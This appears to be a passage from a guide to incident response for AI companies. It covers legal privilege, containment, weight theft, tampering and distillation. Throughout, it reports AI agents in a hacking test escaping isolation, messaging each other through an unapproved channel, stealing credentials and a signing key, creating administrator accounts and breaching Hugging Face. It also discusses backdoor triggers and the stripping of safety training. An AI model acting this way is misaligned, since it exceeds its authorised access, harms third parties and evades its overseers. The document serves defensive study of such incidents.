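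For this reason, companies often have an outside law firm hire the investigators. Capital One tried this after an intruder took data on about 106 million people in the United States and Canada in 2019. Capital One already had a statement of work with Mandiant, and its law firm signed an agreement with Mandiant for the same kinds of work, except that Mandiant would now report to the lawyers. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. In May 2020, a magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand it over, and a district judge upheld the order in June.

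The court asked whether Mandiant would have written a substantially similar report if nobody had expected a lawsuit, and Capital One failed to show that the answer was no. The bank already had Mandiant on a retainer for this work and had originally paid for the retainer as a "business critical" expense, not a legal one. The bank had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm, which suggested that the report had ordinary business uses.

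Two rulings in 2021 also required companies to disclose reports by outside investigators. The law firm Clark Hill argued in a federal court in Washington, D.C., that it had run two investigations after a cyberattack, an ordinary one and a separate one for its lawyers. The judge found too little evidence that the ordinary investigation had established what happened, and ordered Clark Hill to disclose the report from the investigation for its lawyers. In Pennsylvania, the convenience-store chain Rutter's had to hand over a report by the security firm Kroll, partly because the contract described the work as finding out whether a breach had occurred, which a company would want to know even if nobody sued.

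Companies have also won such disputes. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target had one team investigate for the payment-card companies and another advise its lawyers. In 2015, a federal court in Minnesota let it withhold most of the second team's work. These are all trial-court decisions, which do not bind other courts, but lawyers have drawn similar lessons from them. Many now keep the retainer as an ordinary business contract and sign a separate agreement once an incident begins. The second agreement has its own description of the work, the legal department pays for it, and different people carry it out. The resulting report goes only to people who need it for legal advice.

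A separate investigation by counsel's experts is expensive for an AI company, because they may have no experience with model stores. It is sensible for the retained team to establish the facts and write them up for the engineers, on the assumption that a court may order the report disclosed. Counsel's experts can then use those facts to advise on liability without repeating the whole investigation. The company gives up some secrecy, but its engineers get the findings while they are still repairing the system.

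### What secrecy costs other defenders

Efforts to preserve legal privilege can weaken security, including the company's own. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people, among them lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend security improvements, limit their direct contact with the client's staff and restrict who may read the investigators' conclusions. Some lawyers also prefer investigators who do not already know the client's network, which removes the main advantage of a retainer.

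Keeping investigation reports private also hurts other defenders. AI companies use many of the same software packages and cloud services, so a flaw that one of them finds during an investigation probably exists at others. Lawyers raise the serious objection that a company may stop asking for written reports if it expects its investigator's every guess to appear in court, and then nobody would learn from the investigation. Early reports also contain mistakes, which is another reason not to publish them.

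The July case shows that companies can use lawyers and still publish. OpenAI reported flaws to the maker of the package software that its models had exploited, and both companies published detailed timelines. But each company chose what to include, and their investigators' own reports have not appeared. A retainer can reduce this problem if it allows the team to send indicators of compromise to other companies, and newly found flaws to the software's maker, within a fixed time such as 24 hours. Courts give those facts little protection anyway, so the company gives up little by sharing them. Its lawyers can still review the wider conclusions.

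### The outside firms in the July case

OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as one of several outside experts retained to assist its outside lawyers. Companies use this arrangement to support a claim of legal privilege, although OpenAI's public accounts do not mention one. In its update of 29 July, OpenAI wrote that it had worked with CrowdStrike and other advisers since the early days of the response. The advisers were checking OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done in its own network and Hugging Face's, and how third parties were affected. According to OpenAI's final report, the advisers also helped identify changes to its technology, policies and procedures.

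That leaves out most of what another company would want to know before hiring such a firm. OpenAI does not say when CrowdStrike started, whether the two already had a retainer, or which findings CrowdStrike corrected. "Validating" findings could mean examining the original disks and logs, or it could mean reading OpenAI's draft and asking questions, which would be much weaker evidence.

More is known about the separate review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI did not pay them for the review. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their published analysis is 91 pages long and OpenAI's own report is 37. In an extract reproduced in beSpacific's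 *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

But their review cannot replace a published forensic report, because they studied how the models reasoned and cooperated, and OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the first takeover of the package server in June and the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network on 19 July.

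Even less is public about the specialists at Hugging Face. The company's 16 July disclosure lists two tasks for them, investigating the intrusion and reviewing the company's security policies and procedures, but does not name them or say when they began. Hugging Face presents the AI-assisted log analysis as its own work. On 27 July it published a much fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which noze describes as the victim's report, still without independent forensic confirmation. Because the specialists are unnamed, outsiders cannot check whether any firm worked for both companies.

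## Declaring an incident and containing it

Once triage suggests that an alert is real, responders have to choose between acting immediately, which may disrupt the company, and waiting, which may help the attacker. They usually have to decide before they know how the attacker got in or how far the attack has spread.

### The first hours

1. Declare the incident. A declaration wakes the right people and gives them permission to take disruptive steps. Too many false ones make staff slow to respond, but a late one leaves the intruder free while analysts argue about what they are seeing. Fixed thresholds shorten the argument. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from IANS, a firm that advises security teams, recommends setting them for AI agents' unauthorised access, scanning, use of credentials, persistence in a system and attempts to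 bypass controls.
2. Name an incident commander. The first responder should hold the role until someone else explicitly takes it over. It is tempting to choose the best investigator, but that person would then spend the night on calls instead of reading logs. Someone who can coordinate and decide is usually a better choice.
3. Set the severity. Rating an incident by what the logs confirm avoids exaggeration, but the logs may lag behind a fast intruder. It is safer to rate it by what the intruder could reach, and the commander can lower the rating later. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* adds that severity depends on context. A model that gives wrong medical guidance is more dangerous than one that gets trivia wrong.
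4. Save evidence. CoSAI recommends forensic copies before containment, while Microsoft puts containment before investigation. Copying recent logs is quick, but copying 2 terabytes of a machine's memory at a gigabyte a second takes 33 minutes, which is too long to leave an intruder connected. Responders can instead disconnect the machine from the network and leave it switched on, which preserves the memory. They should shut it down immediately only if a program on it is destroying data.
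5. Cut access by ending the intruder's sessions and closing the routes they used. Watching first can reveal other stolen accounts, and an intruder who notices a partial block may switch to an account that nobody has found. But automated attackers make watching expensive. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from running code in one place to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Responders should watch only if the intruder cannot reach weights, customers' data or other companies, and only for a fixed time, such as an hour.
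6. Revoke credentials. Cancelling them one at a time limits disruption but warns the intruder, so responders should cancel all the exposed ones together. Cancelling a password may not cancel access tokens, the passes that a system issues after a login. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents obtained tokens valid for a year, though without administrator rights. If the intruder may have copied a signing key, which a server uses to mark its tokens as genuine, responders must replace the key too, even though this will interrupt every program that relies on it.
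7. Isolate the affected systems. The company can usually keep serving customers from clean machines if the intruder cannot read prompts or change replies. If the intruder can, the company should stop, because each further request may expose a customer. It can sometimes avoid a full stop by returning to an earlier version of the model.
8. Watch for a return. Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage of the repair, with written criteria for ending it, because a model that passes one test may behave differently in the next. Watching ties up staff, but OpenAI's first clean-up shows the risk of stopping early. It put a rebuilt package server online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that day, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild.

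A company could start with three levels of severity.

| Level | When it applies | Example | Response at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | An intruder could control weights, administrator accounts or customers' data, or the company's own agents have entered someone else's systems | An unknown administrator account on a training cluster | Wake the commander and contain immediately |
| High | Someone or something has gained limited access to one system | A thief is using a customer's API key | Page the analyst and contain within an hour |
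| Low | An attempt failed | The system refused logins from an unfamiliar address | Open a ticket |

Repeated failures should raise the incident level, particularly when they come from the company's own agents. An agent can keep trying all night, and in July the agents shared what had worked with each other.

### Who may stop a model at night

Microsoft's readiness test requires a company to be able to take at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to find the root cause. This is a low bar for theft, because the thief in the earlier playbook example could copy the 500-gigabyte model nine times in an hour. The 60 minutes also start only at the declaration, so a company that hesitates for a day before declaring can still pass.

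CoSAI's responsibility table makes the incident commander accountable for declaring an incident and taking a model offline, while machine-learning engineers carry out both steps. The company consults its lawyers before a model goes offline and informs its communications staff. CoSAI tells companies to adapt the table, and any company that operates at night will have to. An incident has no commander until it is declared, so whoever is on call must be able to declare one alone. When taking a model offline at night, the company should inform its lawyers instead of waiting for their advice. The table also has no entry for stopping a training run or an evaluation.

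Japan's AI Safety Institute proposes an AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS) that extends ordinary incident response to AI. Its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) recommends that the chief AI officer and the chief information security officer lead the preparations, but does not assign individual decisions. It also recommends an isolated control interface with higher privileges that keeps working during an incident. Staff with permission to stop a model cannot do so if an intruder controls the accounts needed to stop it.

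The following division would suit a company that trains and serves its own models.

| Action | Who may take it at night without asking | Who must be told immediately | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one machine or account | A playbook or the on-call analyst | Its owner | The on-call analyst |
| Pause an evaluation | Any on-call responder | The evaluation's owner | The incident commander |
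| Pause a training run | Any on-call responder or researcher | The head of training | The commander and the head of training together |
| Switch off the tools of a customer-facing agent | The on-call engineer | Customer support | The commander |
| Take a customer-facing model offline | The commander | Executives, lawyers and customer support | The commander and an executive together |
| Wipe a machine or delete a checkpoint | Nobody | Not applicable | Nobody |

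One person can stop a training run, since a mistaken stop wastes only a known amount of computing time. Restarting it requires two people because doing so by mistake can let an attack continue. An attacker who steals one responder's account could still halt the company's most expensive run, so the stop control should need a separate login, and the system should phone a second person whenever someone uses it.

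### Containment by type of system

CoSAI recommends different steps for different designs. Most of the steps in the second column below come from CoSAI, and the last column lists what may remain after responders take them.

| System | How to contain it | What to copy first | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | Filter prompts and replies, limit request rates, block the attacker's account | Prompts, replies, settings and model version | Reworded prompts that pass the filter |
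| Model with memory | Isolate the session, stop new entries, then reset the memory | Stored memories and conversation history | Planted entries in other users' memories |
| Retrieval system | Quarantine the suspect source and check what the system retrieves | The documents and their search index | Other documents from the same attacker |
| Agent with tools | Switch off the tools and reduce permissions | Tool calls and a list of credentials used | Accounts the agent created, jobs it scheduled and data it stored elsewhere |

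For a plain model, CoSAI also suggests lowering the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. This makes replies more predictable and a filter easier to test, but it will not stop a prompt that already works reliably. For a model with memory, the order of the steps matters because a reset destroys the planted text that investigators need. A system that combines retrieval with tools needs the steps for both.

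Agents are the hardest to contain because much of what they do happens outside the model. Taking the model offline does not revoke a password the agent has copied or delete an account it has made. If several agents are involved, responders also have to close the channel the agents use to communicate, or another agent can continue the work of one that has stopped.

The AI Safety Institute wants companies to isolate the smallest possible part of a system, such as one data source or one external service. In one of its invented scenarios, an attacker plants an instruction in a call centre's database of answers, and the AI tells customers that all returns are free. A prepared company notices the altered entry and switches to a backup database without interrupting the service, while an unprepared one cannot find the cause and suspends its use of AI.

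This works only if responders know where the intruder is. The institute mentions that responders may underestimate the scope, but it is mainly concerned with needless shutdowns. OpenAI contained too little on 5 and 6 July, when it repaired one server and blocked the weaknesses it knew about, and agents soon found other weaknesses. When the scope is unknown, it is safer to isolate a large part of the system and reopen each part once the evidence shows it is clean.

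### The decision of 27 June 2026

The port-sweep alert of 27 June gave OpenAI a chance to stop the agents two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. Responders traced the alert to a hacking test called ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not necessary.

A reasonable argument for this advice was that agents in a hacking test will scan and attack things, so most alerts about them are probably harmless. But the responders already knew that these agents were communicating through an unapproved channel and using a shared server to reach further into the network. Under IANS's thresholds, the scanning alone would have counted as an incident. OpenAI is now drafting its own escalation triggers, which include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get round a boundary.

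Stopping would also have caused little disruption, because no customer depended on the test and OpenAI could have run it again. The agents had gained administrator rights the evening before, but the first commands they are confirmed to have run on the server with those rights were on 29 June. Stopping on 27 June would have prevented this only if responders had also searched the server and removed the accounts the agents had created. Otherwise, agents in other runs could have found the same access through the message board.

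OpenAI does not explain why the staff gave this advice, or who could have overruled them. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The outside review by METR and Redwood Research does not explain the advice either, because it starts with the events of 7 July.

### OpenAI's containment of 19 and 20 July

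The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the test came more than three weeks later. The table shows what happened between that alert and the first clean-up.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool raises an alert about unusual identity-related calls |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine that runs the package server |
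| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete the account created at 16:48 |

Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stop, and the agents did most of the damage listed in the table during that time. OpenAI does not say when it declared an incident, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met Microsoft's 60-minute test.

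According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a reconstruction based on the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference, the first credentials were cancelled on 19 July. In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and ended six pods (groups of running programs) that models had started. They also disabled 311 repositories on the package server. Repositories normally hold software packages, but the agents had been using these to exchange messages, including credentials and attack methods.

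Later that day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company. It initially denied outbound network access to every workload in the affected research environment. It also cut that environment off from the package server, and later removed the server. Responders saved the files that the agents had left in an outside storage account, then removed them from public view. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face because the files included Hugging Face credentials.

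Stopping the agents before removing their accounts made sense, because running agents could have created new accounts. But the newest administrator account remained in place for more than seven hours after responders began stopping the agents, and any agent they had missed could have used it.

The agents had also regained administrator access on 19 July by using a stolen signing key to make themselves new credentials. Other agents had stolen the key on 13 July, and these agents found a copy. Deleting accounts would not have prevented this. OpenAI did not know about the theft before the alert, so it had no reason to replace the key earlier.

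The company stopped the test first and the models later. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving the family of research models and locked down their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. To take a model offline quickly, a company needs an up-to-date list of every copy and where it is running.

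### A failure of incident response?

Several security experts consulted by IANS judged OpenAI's response harshly. Jake Williams argued that the security team clearly knew agents were exploiting the package server but failed to add monitoring that would catch the next attempt. Williams called this "nothing short of negligence". Jessica Hebenstreit thought OpenAI's report made the company look worse because it revealed so many failures and missing controls.

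On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI took the compromised server offline, saved its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and restricted what agents could ask the rebuilt server to do. These measures were not trivial, but Williams is right about the monitoring. OpenAI lists no new monitoring among them, and it could have caught warnings like the three failed attempts of 6 July.

The company answers, in part, that the relevant knowledge did not reach the people in charge. One internal team had noticed the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand its significance. This makes negligence by the July responders less likely, but it means the company's escalation process had failed weeks earlier.

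OpenAI published two slightly different admissions on 26 August. In its technical report, it concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it uses "should" instead of "could" and acknowledges that weaknesses in its response and escalation contributed to the incident. OpenAI also blames previously unknown software flaws and the absence of its usual safeguards from the test. Those explain how the agents got out, but not the advice of 27 June, which came after responders had seen what the agents were doing.

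### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed what happens when responders are unsure whether an alert is real. Its monitoring software checks the models' written reasoning and actions, and is designed to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page security and research staff at any hour. Those staff may end the experiment immediately, and should pause it if they cannot show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false.

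The responders on 27 June let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, uncertainty is a reason to pause. The company is also building a system that will stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page, and it wants shutdowns in severe cases to eventually be fully automatic.

If OpenAI had applied the same limit to the alert of 19 July and paged someone immediately, it would have paused the test by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. Even if the page had taken another 30 minutes, the pause would have come in time. This assumes the responders would have known which runs to pause. OpenAI describes the rule as part of its monitoring of models' reasoning, but the limit should also apply to alerts from ordinary security tools, such as this one.

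The rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June, because the rule depends on what counts as a false alarm. The responders had established that the port sweep came from a known test, and a tired analyst could easily have recorded the alert as a false alarm. The company should define a false alarm as an alert for activity that did not happen or that someone had specifically authorised.

OpenAI has published some evidence that its new monitoring is fast. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a series of automated checks that lead to a human response. When OpenAI replayed the July activity through this system, it alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions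 during training*. OpenAI ran this test itself, after improving its monitoring to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in July, so the result probably overstates how well the system would detect a different attack.

In September, a configuration error let an OpenAI model reach the internet during training. Monitoring flagged the access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) for its most advanced models while it strengthened their isolation.

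### What needless pauses cost

Pausing a small evaluation costs very little, but pausing a large training run will always cost far more. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, a four-hour pause wastes $1,200 for an evaluation on 100 chips and $120,000 for a training run on 10,000 chips. Repeating half an hour of training since the last checkpoint might add about $15,000.

The larger pause might prevent $20 million of harm in a real attack and cost $135,000 if made by mistake. Under the rule from the section on playbooks, it is then worthwhile as long as more than about one alert in 150 is real. Few companies could show within 30 minutes that the chance of a real attack was lower than that.

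If false alarms caused three needless pauses a week, they would cost about $21 million a year and add nearly eight days to a training run that would otherwise take 100. A company competing to release a model first might mind the delay more than the money, and its staff could come under pressure to dismiss alerts just before the 30 minutes run out. To counter this, the company should require written evidence for each dismissal and have someone outside the research team review a sample every month.

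OpenAI has accepted much longer pauses than the rule requires. It reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing new kinds of failure. An employee who posts as roon noted that this came "at expense to internal acceleration", according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused training of its Astra model for two weeks, according to the journalist Alex Heath, whom Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, and the company acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research.

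OpenAI used those weeks to improve security and test its models, so they show the disruption that a late response can cause, but not the disruption from a false alarm. If the company had stopped the test for a day on 27 June and searched the package server, it might have avoided at least part of the delay.

Automatic shutdown needs different limits for different systems. An internal evaluation should stop by default if nobody answers the page. If a model that serves customers did the same, an attacker who learned how to trigger the alert could take the service down. For that model, the system should respond to an unanswered page by switching off the agent's tools or restricting new sessions while it pages the next person.

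## Responding to theft or tampering of model weights and other model assets

Responders should find out early whether an intruder altered the model's files or copied them, because cutting off the intruder's access fixes neither problem. The company can replace an altered file, but it cannot take back a copy. Different steps apply when someone has imitated the model by querying its public interface, or has taken the prompts, documents and keys used with it.

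| What happened | First question | First step | What the company can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copied the weights | Did a full copy leave? | Close the routes out and save the transfer logs | The thief can keep running the copy |
| Someone altered the weights or training data | Which versions contain the change? | Stop all model updates | Users have already received the altered model's replies |
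| Someone is imitating the model through mass queries | Which accounts belong together? | Map the linked accounts, then ban them all at once | The imitator keeps the answers it has collected |
| Someone took prompts, retrieval data or keys | What does each item reveal or open? | Cancel the keys | The thief has read the documents |

One attack can cause several of these harms. For example, an intruder often needs a key to copy weights, so suspected weight theft should also trigger the procedure for stolen keys.

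### How to tell whether a copy of the weights left

1. List every place that held the weights, including backups, old checkpoints and staff computers. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, noted that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops.
2. Read the access logs for each place and count how many different pieces of the model each account read. Storage logs will not show an intruder who copied the weights from a serving machine's memory, so responders should treat every machine that had the model loaded and that the intruder controlled as a possible source.
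3. Add up the outbound traffic from those places by destination, from the earliest sign of the intruder until responders closed the routes.
4. Look for staging sites, where thieves collect files before moving them on. From 9 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents kept credentials, attack code and stolen responses in somebody else's account at an outside storage service. They also copied a private dataset to a machine at another cloud company a few hours before it reached OpenAI's network, and uploaded a bundle of Hugging Face's source code to Hugging Face's own cloud storage. Investigators who had assumed that the victim's own storage was safe would have missed the bundle.
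5. Search for the model elsewhere. Hosting sites can look for files with the same hash, but converting the weights to another format changes the hash. Responders can also send a suspicious model a set of unusual prompts and compare its answers with those of the original.

Transfer times help with the third step. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. On a connection of 1 gigabit per second, a copy takes:

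8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

Copying one terabyte of model weights at 10 megabits per second takes about 9.3 days. Storing each parameter at lower precision makes the files smaller and faster to copy, and a thief would probably choose the smallest version that works well.

| Speed per second | 4 bits per parameter (0.5 TB) | 8 bits (1 TB) | 16 bits (2 TB) |
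|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits | 4.6 days | 9.3 days | 18.5 days |
| 100 megabits | 11.1 hours | 22.2 hours | 1.9 days |
| 1 gigabit | 1.1 hours | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 10 gigabits | 6.7 minutes | 13.3 minutes | 26.7 minutes |

This arithmetic can sometimes rule out a theft. If an intruder had access for three hours and the only route out was limited to 10 megabits per second, at most 13.5 gigabytes could have left, or 1.35% of the 1-terabyte model.

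The limit has to apply to the whole network. The agents at Hugging Face ran code on 41 machines. If each machine has its own limit of 10 megabits per second, an intruder who controls that many can send a different piece of the weights from each and finish in about 5.4 hours.

A slow theft can also go unnoticed in a busy service's traffic. At 10 megabits per second, a thief removes 108 gigabytes a day. That stands out if the service normally sends 4 gigabytes of text a day, but adds only 2.7% if it sends 4 terabytes. Responders should therefore measure traffic where it leaves the weight storage and the serving machines, before it mixes with other traffic.

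In 2025, Anthropic listed limits on outbound bandwidth and two-person authorisation for certain actions among its protections for model weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an assessment of security at the leading AI companies, Anthropic enforced its bandwidth limits through the network, while stricter standards require enforcement in hardware. An intruder who took over the network's software could have raised the limit, and responders could then no longer rely on it to calculate how much data had left the network.

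### What a company can do about stolen weights

A thief can copy stolen weights like any other file, run them on any suitable machines and never contact the company's servers, so the company cannot switch them off. Changing the encryption keys helps only in some cases.

| What the thief has | What changing the keys achieves |
|---|---|
| The key but not the file | The stolen key becomes useless once the company has encrypted the weights again and deleted the old files |
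| The encrypted file but not the key | It does not affect the stolen file, which stays locked unless the old key leaks. The company should destroy every copy of that key |
| Both, or an unencrypted copy | Nothing for that copy, though later checkpoints are safer |

Many storage systems encrypt each file with its own key and then encrypt that key with a master key. If the company changes only the master key, a thief who already has the file's key can still open the file. The company has to re-encrypt the weights themselves with a new key, which takes longer.

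Hardware requirements do little to stop a thief from running a stolen model. Holding 1 terabyte of weights in memory takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which a criminal group could rent. The police may be able to arrest the thief and seize machines, but they can't establish that no other copy exists. Hosting companies can take down public copies if the model's owner tells them what to look for. Takedowns slow the spread of a leak, but they don't stop a thief who keeps the model private from using it.

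The company should also warn people and organizations that could be attacked with the stolen model. The warning has to include what the model can do, because defenders need to prepare differently for a model that finds software flaws than for one that writes convincing scams. The company should include this even though some executives will worry that it advertises the model to other criminals, because the thief already knows what the model can do. The next section covers the company's legal duties to report the theft.

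Safeguards in a stolen model will not last. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the misuse of AI, removed the safety training from Llama 2, whose weights are public, for a few hundred dollars, as its director recounted in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024). The filters that check prompts and replies on a company's service are separate programs, so the thief can leave them out.

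Theft also makes the public service easier to attack. With a private copy, the thief can test millions of prompts without the company noticing and then use the successful ones against the public model. The company should strengthen the filters around the public model and replace the model if the filters prove too weak. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the company should use its own copy to find and fix flaws in its systems before the thief exploits them.

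### Altered weights

As the section on monitoring described, a server can compare the hash of the weights it loads with an approved list. An intruder who can edit the list can defeat that check, so a digital signature is safer. When the company approves a model, it signs the hash with a private key, and each server loads the weights only if the signature matches the company's public key. An intruder who alters the weights needs the private key to sign them again, so the company should keep that key in a separate device that signs only when two people approve.

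If the company suspects tampering, responders should take these steps:

1. Stop all model updates, so that an altered version cannot spread to more servers.
2. Compute the hash of every stored and loaded copy on a machine that the intruder could not reach, and check the signatures there.
3. Save any copy that fails, and compare its numbers with those of the approved version. This shows exactly which parts of the model changed, though seldom what the change does.
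4. Choose a replacement that the company signed before the earliest sign of the intruder, which, as at OpenAI, may come months before the alert.
5. Check the programs and settings around the model, because an intruder can change a model's replies without touching its weights.

The last problem occurred during the July events, when, according to OpenAI, agents made its package server store a program of their own under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload had run it. A machine that requested the trusted program by name could have received the agents' version, but it would have rejected that version if it had requested a particular hash and checked the result.

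Checks at loading also miss changes that an intruder makes later, such as sending users' requests to a different model. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which lists the company's safety goals and its progress on them, reports that by October 2026 the company had built a prototype to detect such changes. The prototype runs on Anthropic's production service and checks that replies come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, which revealed one rare and harmless fault. The company has not reported how well the prototype detects deliberate tampering.

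### Training data poisoned before signing

A signature proves only that nobody has changed the model file since the company signed it. If an attacker poisoned the training data before then, the company will sign a model that already contains hidden behaviour, and every later signature check will pass.

Companies can record the hash of each dataset and which training runs used it. The hashes can reveal changes made after the data arrives, but not bad examples that someone planted on a public website before the company copied it. Reading a sample of the data is also an unreliable way to find such examples. If an attacker plants 100 among a million, reviewers who read 5,000 at random have only about a 39% chance of seeing even one, and they would still have to recognise it.

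Anthropic used to review a representative sample of the data and rewards from the later stages of training, to check that they matched the principles it wants its Claude models to follow. It stopped doing this routinely because it found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. A recent repeat flagged nothing either. These results are mildly reassuring about the company's ordinary mistakes, but they are little evidence against tampering by an attacker who makes each example look normal.

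As of 2026, testing a finished model for tampering can confirm that it is unsafe but not that it is clean. If a model answers 3,000 random prompts without a problem, testers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than about 0.1% of similar prompts. Those prompts would not include an attacker's trigger phrase, so the model could pass any number of such tests and still respond to the trigger every time.

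Auditors can also look for hidden goals and examine a model's internal workings. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it did not believe its Claude Opus 4.6 model had dangerous coherent goals, and rated the overall risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible. This conclusion depends partly on Anthropic's judgement that the model was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), based on an unredacted copy, described the evidence as generally clear but called for more analysis in some places.

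Those audits were mainly about goals a model might develop by itself. A planted trigger could be harder to find because it may affect only one narrow kind of request. Companies can test their auditors on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic has tested its safety arguments in this way, though less extensively than it intended.

When responders know that someone tampered with a model, the right remedy depends on when it happened.

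| When the tampering happened | Remedy |
|---|---|
| After the company signed the model | Reload the signed version |
| During fine-tuning, the shorter training that shapes a finished model's behaviour | Return to the checkpoint from before fine-tuning, remove the bad data and repeat it |
| During the main training, at a known point | Return to the last checkpoint before that point and continue without the bad data |
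| During the main training, at an unknown point | Train again from the beginning, or retire the model |

Leaving the model in place and training out the bad behaviour may work if testers can reproduce that behaviour. But if they have not found the trigger, they can't tell whether the extra training removed the behaviour or only made it rarer in tests.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint is expensive. At the last section's illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, repeating ten days of training on 10,000 chips costs $7.2 million. Good records of which data the model was trained on each day could save much of that. If the company needs the suspect model while it retrains, it should remove the model's access to tools, code and credentials.

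### Imitation through mass queries

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can also use it to copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is the most detailed public account of a response. The company accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in violation of its terms and its ban on commercial use in China.

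| Developer | Exchanges | What the queries targeted | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship | Shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
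| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Request data, and timing that matched the company's product plans |

A limit on each account would not have worked, because sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts average about 670 each, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. The individual prompts also looked harmless. A typical one asked the model to act as an expert data analyst. The campaigns were recognizable because variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

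Responders should therefore group accounts by payment method, timing, network address and wording before banning any. A short delay is easier to justify here than with stolen weights, because each further answer adds little to the loss, while banning one account warns the others. Once responders have mapped the group, they should ban all its accounts together and close the sign-up route those accounts used. Anthropic found that imitators most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened the checks on all three.

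Bans have limited effect. The developers bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. The resellers also mixed these queries with unrelated customers' requests, so a broad ban would cut off some of those customers too. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

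Later events also suggest that bans do not end distillation. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* summarises cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model. Anthropic first gave outsiders access to a Mythos model in April 2026, so that case must have come after the February announcement.

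Providers can also make their models' answers less useful for training imitator models. Anthropic is developing ways to do this without making the service worse for customers. It already tries to detect prompts that ask a model to write out its reasoning step by step, since that reasoning is especially valuable to an imitator. But honest customers want to see the reasoning too, which limits how much a provider can hide.

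Anthropic has an interest in this account because it competes with the three developers and uses the episode to argue for American export controls it already supported. It has high confidence in its attributions but has not published the underlying records. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. This gives Anthropic's account some support, though OpenAI is also a competitor. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusations in a long dispute over how to distinguish fraud from standard industry practice. The fake accounts are the strongest part of Anthropic's case, since they broke its terms whether or not distillation itself is acceptable.

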